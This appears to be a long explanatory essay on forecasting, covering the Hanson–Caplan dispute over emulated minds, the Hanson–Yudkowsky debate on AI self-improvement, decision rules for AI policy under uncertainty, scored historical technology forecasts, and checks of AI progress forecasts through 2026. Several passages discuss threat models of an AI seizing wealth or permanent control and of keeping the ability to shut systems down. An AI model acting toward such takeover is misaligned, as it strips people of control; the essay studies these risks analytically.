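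On the economics website Econlib (2016), Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong if he is right that ems would be docile. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered the figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson tallied the 23 claims that Caplan had examined. He set aside four as misreadings or matters that Caplan hadn't really judged, and found that Caplan accepted seven of the other 19, which made the book 63% wrong by Caplan's judgment. Half of the remaining disagreements came from the question of docility. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research showing otherwise.

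Hanson has the stronger evidence in that exchange, since he had cited many studies of productivity and Caplan had cited none. But Caplan's more general point still holds. The method is supposed to rely on standard theory, but no standard theory covers which people companies would copy if they could copy anyone, and much of the forecast depends on that.

Caplan also questioned Hanson's hope that ems would let ordinary people keep their wealth. He argued that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance in each generation that they seize everything adds up to about 40% a year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. Hanson treats a thousand times human speed as typical, and at that speed a year would contain about 40 generations of 25 years each, making the chance about 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson answered, as quoted on Econlib,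 that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what follows the year or two the era would last, which people deciding whether to allow ems would particularly want to know.

The book's main assumption also looks less plausible now. Hanson thought that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, but trained AI models have since advanced much faster than brain emulation. According to *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, people who put most of their effort into one scenario occasionally achieve a lot but usually choose the wrong one, and they should concentrate more only as they learn more about the probabilities. One economist could reasonably spend years on ems when few others were doing so, but it would have been a mistake for everyone to plan around them.

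### The 2008 debate

Hanson had already defended his forecast of monthly doubling against Yudkowsky in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until it is so far ahead that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and gave Douglas Engelbart's project as a real case that came close. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding a few years later and had not taken over any industry. Hanson concluded that good tools require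 thousands of small insights from a large community, and he saw no reason why a small AI project would be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because the people using the better tools still had the same brains. He thought nearly all of history had this limit. Evolution has produced ever more capable animals, but the process of evolution has rarely changed, and scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements, so he thought it was a mistake to extrapolate from past growth. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years or so. He thought a doubling time of one month was too slow for a self-improving AI.

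Hanson tested this theory against the past. If changes to the process that makes improvements matter most, then growth should have sped up most with the first human culture and much less with writing and science. Instead, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to speed up growth by similar amounts. He also didn't think writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky said it hadn't occurred to him to derive such a test, and that growth was a poor measure of progress in design. If wolves became better hunters but needed more food, for example, the land might support fewer of them.

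That reply is fair, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory harder to check. He admitted that his comparisons with evolution supported qualitative predictions at best. Hanson's approach produces numbers that people can test, but it assumes that the next transition will resemble the previous three. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that one should first work out how the event would happen, and use a trend only if it seems to fit. Nobody would use economic growth rates to predict the effects of a nuclear war. This advice is sound when people understand the mechanism as well as physicists understand bombs, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how self-improvement would work.

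If Hanson is right, many AI developers will advance roughly together, and laws and competition will have time to work. If Yudkowsky is right, one project may pull so far ahead that the outcome depends on its system's goals, which people would have to get right beforehand. The difference supports Hanson's view that people need a forecast to know where to push.

Hanson also showed how to steer without a complete forecast. He listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race outdoes its rivals. For instance, leaks of information and shared standards reduce the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices increases it. Someone who fears a single winner can therefore promote shared standards without knowing when the race will end or who is ahead. This advice still relies on a conditional forecast, that the gap will be smaller if standards are shared, which could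 be wrong if self-improvement were so fast that rivals had no time to copy anything.

### What a decision requires

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave another reason to forecast in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They granted that experts are bad at predicting AI but argued that uncertainty doesn't excuse anyone from trying. People have to choose whether to fund research on AI safety, and doing nothing until the evidence improves is one of the choices. How well they choose depends partly on whether AI arrives soon.

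A choice doesn't reveal a precise forecast. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving within twenty years might fund safety research because so much is at stake, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% might refuse because they expect the research to fail. The usual decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability given that action.

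Suppose AI progress will be either fast, with probability *p*, or slow. A government can restrict AI, let companies proceed, or adopt a mixed policy, such as allowing development while preparing to halt it. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 100, for the result of each policy at each speed.

| Policy | Value if fast | Value if slow | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 60 | 50 | 50 + 10*p* |
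| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100*p* |
| Mixed | 55 | 90 | 90 − 35*p* |

The mixed policy is better than proceeding when *p* is above 10/65, or about 0.15, and better than restricting when *p* is below 40/45, or about 0.89. Two advisers who put the chance of fast progress at 25% and 80% should still both recommend the mixed policy.

Better forecasting would not help much here. If *p* is 0.5, the mixed policy has an expected value of 72.5. A government that knew in advance whether progress would be fast or slow would restrict AI in the first case and let companies proceed in the second, for an average of 80. Waiting to find out would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the expected value by less than 7.5 points and the government could still restrict AI afterwards.

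The forecast matters more if there is no mixed policy. The government should then restrict AI if *p* is above about 0.45 and let companies proceed if it is below, so advisers who estimate *p* at 0.4 and 0.5 would recommend different policies.

The value of the mixed policy is itself a forecast, and changing it can change which policy is best. Suppose the government would be unable to halt development if progress were fast, so the mixed policy would be worth only 10 in that case instead of 55. It would then not be the best choice for any value of *p*. Even a good baseline forecast of AI progress would not reveal this. The example also simplifies by using the same *p* for every policy. Restrictions would probably slow progress, so the rule uses the probability of each outcome given the action.

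Some people doubt that they have a single number for *p*. In the comments on *Just take the expected value*, one participant recommends averaging over all the models of the world that you find plausible. Another worries that nobody can check how well such models describe the distant future. In the example, a person whose plausible values run from 0.2 to 0.8 needn't settle this, because the mixed policy is best throughout that range, but someone whose values run from 0.05 to 0.95 would have to.

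### Asking less of the forecast

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method called robust decision making, which they presented in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the American research institute RAND. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, when the parties cannot agree on a model of events or on the probabilities. Analysts use computers to test each policy in a very large number of possible futures. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, rather than the best policy for the most likely future. They then find the futures in which it does badly and revise it. The revised policies often include instructions to change course if certain things happen.

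One measure they use is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. In the example, proceeding has a regret of 60 if progress is fast, and restricting has a regret of 50 if it is slow. The mixed policy's regret is never more than 10, so a government could choose it without estimating *p*.

The method's weakness is that someone has to think of the futures. Suppose analysts add one in which progress is so sudden that nobody has time to halt it. Restricting AI beforehand is still worth 60, but the mixed policy and proceeding are both worth 0. The mixed policy now has a maximum regret of 60, and a government minimizing its maximum regret would restrict AI, even if the sudden future had only one chance in a million.

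To avoid that, the government needs at least a rough probability. If fast and slow progress are otherwise equally likely, the mixed policy still has a higher expected value than restricting as long as the chance of sudden progress is below about 23%. But that threshold assumes the worst result is worth 0. If the worst result is human extinction and the government values it at −1,000, the threshold falls to about 1.6%. The decision might then depend on whether the chance is 1% or 3%, which is much harder to estimate than whether it is above 23%.

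In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* makes the same point about many questions concerning AI catastrophes, and adds that experts give different answers when researchers phrase a question differently. These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but they don't show that the risk is small. In the example, a government that ignores the figure and adopts the mixed policy is acting as if the risk were below 1.6%.

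Narayanan and Kapoor proposed resilience as an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong and to recover from it. For example, governments could protect whistleblowers, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and require companies to report incidents. These measures would be useful in many different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

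Resilience works well for harms that leave people able to respond. If criminals use AI to defraud banks, the banks lose money, learn how the fraud worked and improve their checks. Resilience does not work for a first mistake that kills everyone or puts an AI permanently in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to respond because AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. That is a baseline forecast, and their policy would look much less safe if Yudkowsky were right about the speed of self-improvement. Preparing for everything is also expensive, so governments still need some idea of which dangers are most likely.

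Even a superintelligence can't make some forecasts, a limit that Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson base on chaos theory in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 1 unit. If the error starts at a thousandth of a unit, the forecast is useful for about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more. Greater intelligence can't remove the limit because no instrument is perfectly precise. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. It might be possible to forecast averages much further ahead, as people can with the seasons, but in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

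Heninger and Johnson think that parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for this reason, which could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. A commenter replies that manipulators already succeed without predicting exactly what their victims will do. It is also unclear whether AI development is chaotic in this technical sense. New discoveries could make it unpredictable even if it isn't chaotic.

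Another commenter suggests using a superintelligence to find plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Good pinball players already act on such plans. They can't predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, so they continually correct its path to keep it where they can control it and away from the less predictable parts of the table. One participant argues that a very small push could steer a chaotic system far into the future, if you knew its present state precisely enough. Others answer that the effect wouldn't last unless you kept intervening.

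People developing AI could take the same approach as pinball players, by making systems more powerful in small steps and keeping the ability to shut them down. They would not need to predict every step, but they would need to know roughly where they would lose control, which pinball players learn by losing a lot of balls.

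## 1967 to 2023: how long-range technology forecasts have scored

Hardly anyone remembers to check technology forecasts decades after they were made, but a few were famous enough that others went back and scored them. The best known come from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

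### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which spent five years on the work behind the book. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to judge the list. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
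3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave the worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

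Forecasts about computing and communications did much better than the rest, with about 80% correct by Albright's count. He suggested that forecasters in these fields could extend a steady trend of components getting cheaper and more capable, while those predicting hibernation had no similar trend to use.

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought Albright's method was reasonable but found it hard to say how good 45% was. Nobody in 1967 had asked other well-informed people about the same 100 innovations, so he had nothing to compare the figure with. Many items were also vague, such as new techniques for keeping fit, and the judges disagreed most about these.

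Muehlhauser also noted that averaging such ratings is technically improper, because the steps on the scale needn't be equal. He guessed that this made little difference, but he didn't have the individual ratings to check. The cut-off is so strict that one judge could fail a forecast that the other seven thought had come true. If those seven rated it 2 and the eighth rated it 3, the average would be 2.125, which is above the cut-off.

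Muehlhauser mainly criticized Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. That could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they gave most of them a good chance. Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%.

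The Brier score penalizes this confidence. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Even at 65% for each, they would have scored about 0.29. Their list was a useful guide to what might happen, but it would have badly misled a reader who took "very likely" literally.

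### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of them and commissioned a new one, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of these studies.

Vague wording was again a large part of the problem. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others that year expected a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make that forecast true in several different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

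Muehlhauser contrasted these with forecasts he considered precise enough to judge, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But even this one is ambiguous, because new cars averaged about 28 in the government's tests that year, while all cars on the road averaged about 22. Other forecasts were clear but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the researchers found gave substantially different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

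Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Without a comparison method, a high score may only mean the questions were easy. For example, anyone could have predicted in 2009 that more than five billion people would be alive in 2019. Comparing the forecasts with a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data would show how much the forecasters added, but few studies included either.

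Muehlhauser also doubted that many of the forecasters had tried very hard to be accurate, since most of the exercises included no plan to check the results. Nobody had randomly assigned forecasters to methods, so when some did better than others, it was unclear whether their methods had helped.

These problems weaken the claim that long-range forecasting fails as much as the claim that it works. People on both sides usually argue by picking a few forecasts that look brilliant or foolish today. Muehlhauser decided that his own organisation should keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities attached, so that it would eventually have a record to learn from.

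### Two readings of the futurists

His colleague Holden Karnofsky thought a simpler study might still be useful. Many people had told him that past thinkers were so bad at prediction that nobody should try to foresee or steer the long-run future. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They were famous for entertaining readers, so choosing them did not select for accurate forecasters.

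Arb gathered about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and picked out the predictions about technology and its effects. Its scorers marked each one right, wrong, or unclear (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated how surprising it would have been at the time. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The first three rows below leave out the unclear cases, as Karnofsky did, and the last row counts them as wrong.

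| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Rated difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, dated and purely technical | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| All, with unclear cases as wrong | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected vehicles that travelled a foot or two above the ground. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would still have no cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

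Karnofsky called Asimov impressive as a forecaster, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He thought the three had done about as well overall as one might expect of reasonably thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard, and that careful modern forecasters could probably do better.

Less than three months later, the software engineer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Linch (2022), who shared it on a forum, summarised its verdict on the futurists' record as "overall quite bad". Luu scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% (4 of 59 predictions), the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

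Near misses account for some of the gap between these figures and Arb's. Luu dropped predictions that were truly ambiguous but counted near misses as misses. Arb put both in one category, so the last row of the table, which counts that whole category as misses, is stricter than Luu's rule. But Asimov's score falls only from 44% to 35% under that stricter count.

Luu was also stricter about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave Asimov credit for a passage asking whether computers might make sport too predictable to enjoy. Luu would not have scored it, because a string of questions can't turn out false. He also objected to giving credit for saying that an existing trend, such as pollution, would become more noticeable. Removing easy successes like these would lower Arb's percentages further.

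The forecasters also differed. Kurzweil put dates on many bold claims, which makes his failures easy to spot, while the science fiction writers rarely gave dates. When a prediction had no clear date, Arb generally assumed the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who does the scoring. His business partner Peter Diamandis gave him 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Volunteers on the website LessWrong had separately rated predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 received about as many "true" or "weakly true" ratings as "false" or "weakly false" ones, but for 2019 the false ratings outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky judged this record to be somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu replied that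 the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, so adding up all their ratings gave a misleading total. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 were rated plainly true.

Even scorers who use the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The models found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's.

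Luu's strict reading is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction that gives a date. His percentages are weaker evidence of how well people predict in general, because people often become well-known futurists by making startling claims. Karnofsky's reading supports the more modest conclusion that predictions about technology decades ahead can be both surprising and right. It doesn't establish how often they are, because Arb's scorers already knew what had happened when they judged how surprising a prediction was in 1964.

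Luu also looked for people who had done well. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing, and he admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that predicted the web browser would become as important as the operating system. These forecasters knew their subject in detail and paid attention to their own mistakes. But Luu picked them because he remembered them as accurate, so their success doesn't show how often detailed knowledge leads to good forecasts. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Betting this way takes good judgment, but it will rarely make someone the first to foresee a large change.

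### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions before collecting the forecasts. In the studies behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had a complete set of possible answers, such as a country's borders expanding, contracting or staying the same. He could then compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that picked answers at random.

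People often cite this book for the claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser found that the drop was smaller than he had assumed. The book also offers little evidence about longer periods, since only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due by 2005.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), published online in 2023, analysed longer-range forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The researchers chose questions about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. One set was about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and another was about which countries' borders would change.

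The forecasters gave cumulative risks, meaning the probability that the event would happen within 5, 10 or 25 years. These probabilities have to be consistent with each other. If a country has a constant 1% chance each year of acquiring a bomb, the chance is about 5% over five years, 10% over ten and 22% over 25.

With events this rare, a forecaster can score well without knowing much. Suppose 5 of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons. A forecaster who gives every country a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.048. One who gives a 50% chance to ten countries that include all five, and 1% to the rest, scores about 0.025. The second forecast is much more useful to anyone trying to prevent proliferation, because they can concentrate on those ten countries.

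Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes to borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy also fell faster on the topics where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods. In a follow-up, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors called the specialists' success on proliferation the surprise finding, since earlier research had suggested that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists.

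A likely explanation is that a nuclear weapon takes years of visible preparation. A country needs a motive, reactors or enrichment plants, and people who can run them, and a specialist can follow all three. But borders can change suddenly when a government collapses. In 1988, few specialists expected the Soviet Union to break into 15 countries within four years.

The finding still rests on a small number of events. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

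Forecasts of political events give mixed evidence even over a single year. In the Good Judgment Project, a later tournament that Tetlock helped to run, typical forecasters did about as well as chance on one measure a year before a question closed. The best forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, did clearly better than chance, and about as well a year ahead as four months ahead. Such comparisons can exaggerate how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, because many tournament questions are about whether something will happen by a fixed date. Someone asked in January whether an earthquake will happen by December has to consider the whole year. By November, most of the year has passed, so the question is easier even if nobody has got better at predicting earthquakes.

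### Cost curves

One way to test Albright's explanation for the success of the computing forecasts is to forecast a technology's cost by extending its past trend, then measure the error. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), with data on 62 technologies ranging from chemicals to computer hardware. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the data up to that year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

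The two most accurate formulas were a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two usually give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls 20% with each doubling and production doubles every two years, both laws predict a fall of about 11% a year.

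For someone who wants to steer a technology, it matters why its costs fall. If Wright's law describes a cause, so that producing more solar panels makes them cheaper, a government can lower their cost sooner by subsidizing installation. If costs simply fall with time, the subsidy gets more panels installed but doesn't make them cheaper any sooner. A baseline forecast doesn't require choosing between these explanations, but a conditional forecast of the subsidy's effect does, and the historical data don't separate them well.

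In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*. The forecaster estimates the fixed amount by averaging the last *m* yearly changes and then extends it for *t* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

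- The future brings *t* new shocks, which contribute *s*²*t* to the variance of the error.
- The estimated trend is itself off, with a variance of *s*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year for *t* years, which contributes *s*²*t*²/*m*.

The variance of the error in log cost is therefore

*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

With *s* = 0.1, *m* = 10 and *t* = 20, the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 40) = 0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.77, or a factor of about 2.2 in cost. The table applies this to a product that costs $100 today and has been falling in price by 10% a year. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the actual cost should fall within the range about two times in three.

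| Years ahead | Forecast | Factor for one standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $59 | 1.3 | $45 to $78 |
| 10 | $35 | 1.6 | $22 to $55 |
| 20 | $12 | 2.2 | $6 to $26 |
| 30 | $4 | 3.0 | $1 to $13 |

An error of a factor of 2.2 is large, but the forecaster can still be fairly confident that the product will cost less than a third of today's price in 20 years. Beyond *m* years, error in the estimated trend matters more than new shocks, so more history helps. With 40 years of data instead of ten, the 20-year factor falls to about 1.7. The factor depends even more on how erratic the technology is. If *s* is 0.2, the 20-year factor with ten years of data is about 4.7.

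Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies at horizons of up to 20 years. Assuming that each year's shock was independent underestimated the errors, so they used a version in which part of one year's shock carries over into the next. The errors then grew with time roughly as the model predicted. This gives forecasters a tested estimate of how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener lacked.

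Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Simple models based on Moore's and Wright's laws did better than forecasts from expert interviews, though nearly all the methods underestimated progress. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall from 2010 to 2020, made with the large economic models that inform climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over the decade, it fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

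The method has limits even for costs. Long records exist mostly for technologies that succeeded, so the average trend may be too optimistic for a new one. Costs can also rise, as the cost of building nuclear power stations did for decades in several countries. The method also works only for a quantity that people have measured for years. Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip, but many futurists took it to mean that everything about computers would keep doubling. The speed of a single processor largely stopped following that pattern in the mid-2000s, while chips continued to gain components.

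### Which questions people have forecast well

Population forecasts have been among the most accurate, even 20 years ahead. A 1980 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. It overestimated the growth since 1975 by more than a tenth, however. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was also close. The level rose from about 327 in 1972 to about 370, so the forecast overestimated the increase by about a quarter.

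Forecasts of what technology will be able to do have been right more often than forecasts of what people will do with it. Arb's figures for the Big Three show this if we separate the purely technical predictions from those about how technology interacts with the economy or culture.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 110 of 216 (51%) |
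| Economic or cultural | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on the technical predictions, though the samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small and the two kinds of prediction may not have been equally difficult. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on reading many old forecasts, gives a similar impression. It found futurists fairly good at judging what would be feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the long-term social consequences. A Scientific American article on Asimov's predictions for 2014 likewise observed that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine, and in several cases blamed the delay on a lack of will rather than a technical obstacle.

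A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't realize that they would make the extra lines pointless.

The evidence that forecasts can be useful about 20 years ahead is strongest for population, costs with a long and fairly steady history, and slow developments that need visible preparation, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Good forecasters have shown skill at predicting political events without such preparation about a year ahead, but there is much less evidence of skill beyond five years. Predictions about how societies will respond to a technology that doesn't exist yet have sometimes been right over 30 or 50 years, but nobody has found a way to tell beforehand which to believe.

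## 2019 to 2026: how forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter record than forecasts of population or solar costs, but they avoid some of the faults that make older forecasts hard to score. Since 2019, several groups have written precise questions, collected forecasts as numbers or probabilities, and then checked them against the results.

### The Metaculus tournament

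In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions about developments from six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He cautioned that nobody else had checked his analysis thoroughly.

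Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values, and Prieto checked where in it the true value fell. If forecasters are well calibrated, the true value should fall below their 10th percentile about 10% of the time, below their 20th about 20% of the time, and so on. Across all the questions, he found no evidence that the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

Two opposite errors cancelled out in that result. AI models improved faster on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, than the forecasters expected, but computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than they expected. Prieto was wary of concluding from this that AI gets better at tests faster than it affects the world, because some questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months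 may depend on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. On the scale Prieto used, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed values scores 0, and higher scores are better. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than the even spread. When forecasters were too optimistic, it was usually by a wide margin. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th and 50th percentiles. For a calibrated forecaster, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

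Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead did worse than those made less than a year ahead. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists had a much better average of 1.77 on an earlier set of AI questions, but only 11 of those questions were of this type. The tournament's questions may have been harder.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters sometimes overestimate benchmark scores, so readers can't just adjust the forecasts upwards. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, contrary to the idea that AI does well on tests but disappoints in the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* nevertheless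 advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of the overshoot.

By 2026 the error in benchmark forecasts seemed to have changed direction again. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, compared the panel's expectations with recent benchmark results. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

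A small error in timing can produce a large error in a predicted benchmark score. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its mathematics test FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected version by September 2026. A forecaster who predicted this rise but expected it six months too late could have been wrong about the score on a given date by tens of percentage points.

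Some of the boldest predictions failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection, records Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and grades it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but none did.

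### How "AI 2027" compared with 2025

The scenario "AI 2027" is easier to check than most because it contains many specific claims. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people definite hypotheses to consider, even when a particular one is unlikely.

His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had published a forecast in 2021 of AI developments up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten judged in 2025 that he had got nearly all of it right. He had expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen.

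In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they put it nearer 75%.

| Measure | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
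| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
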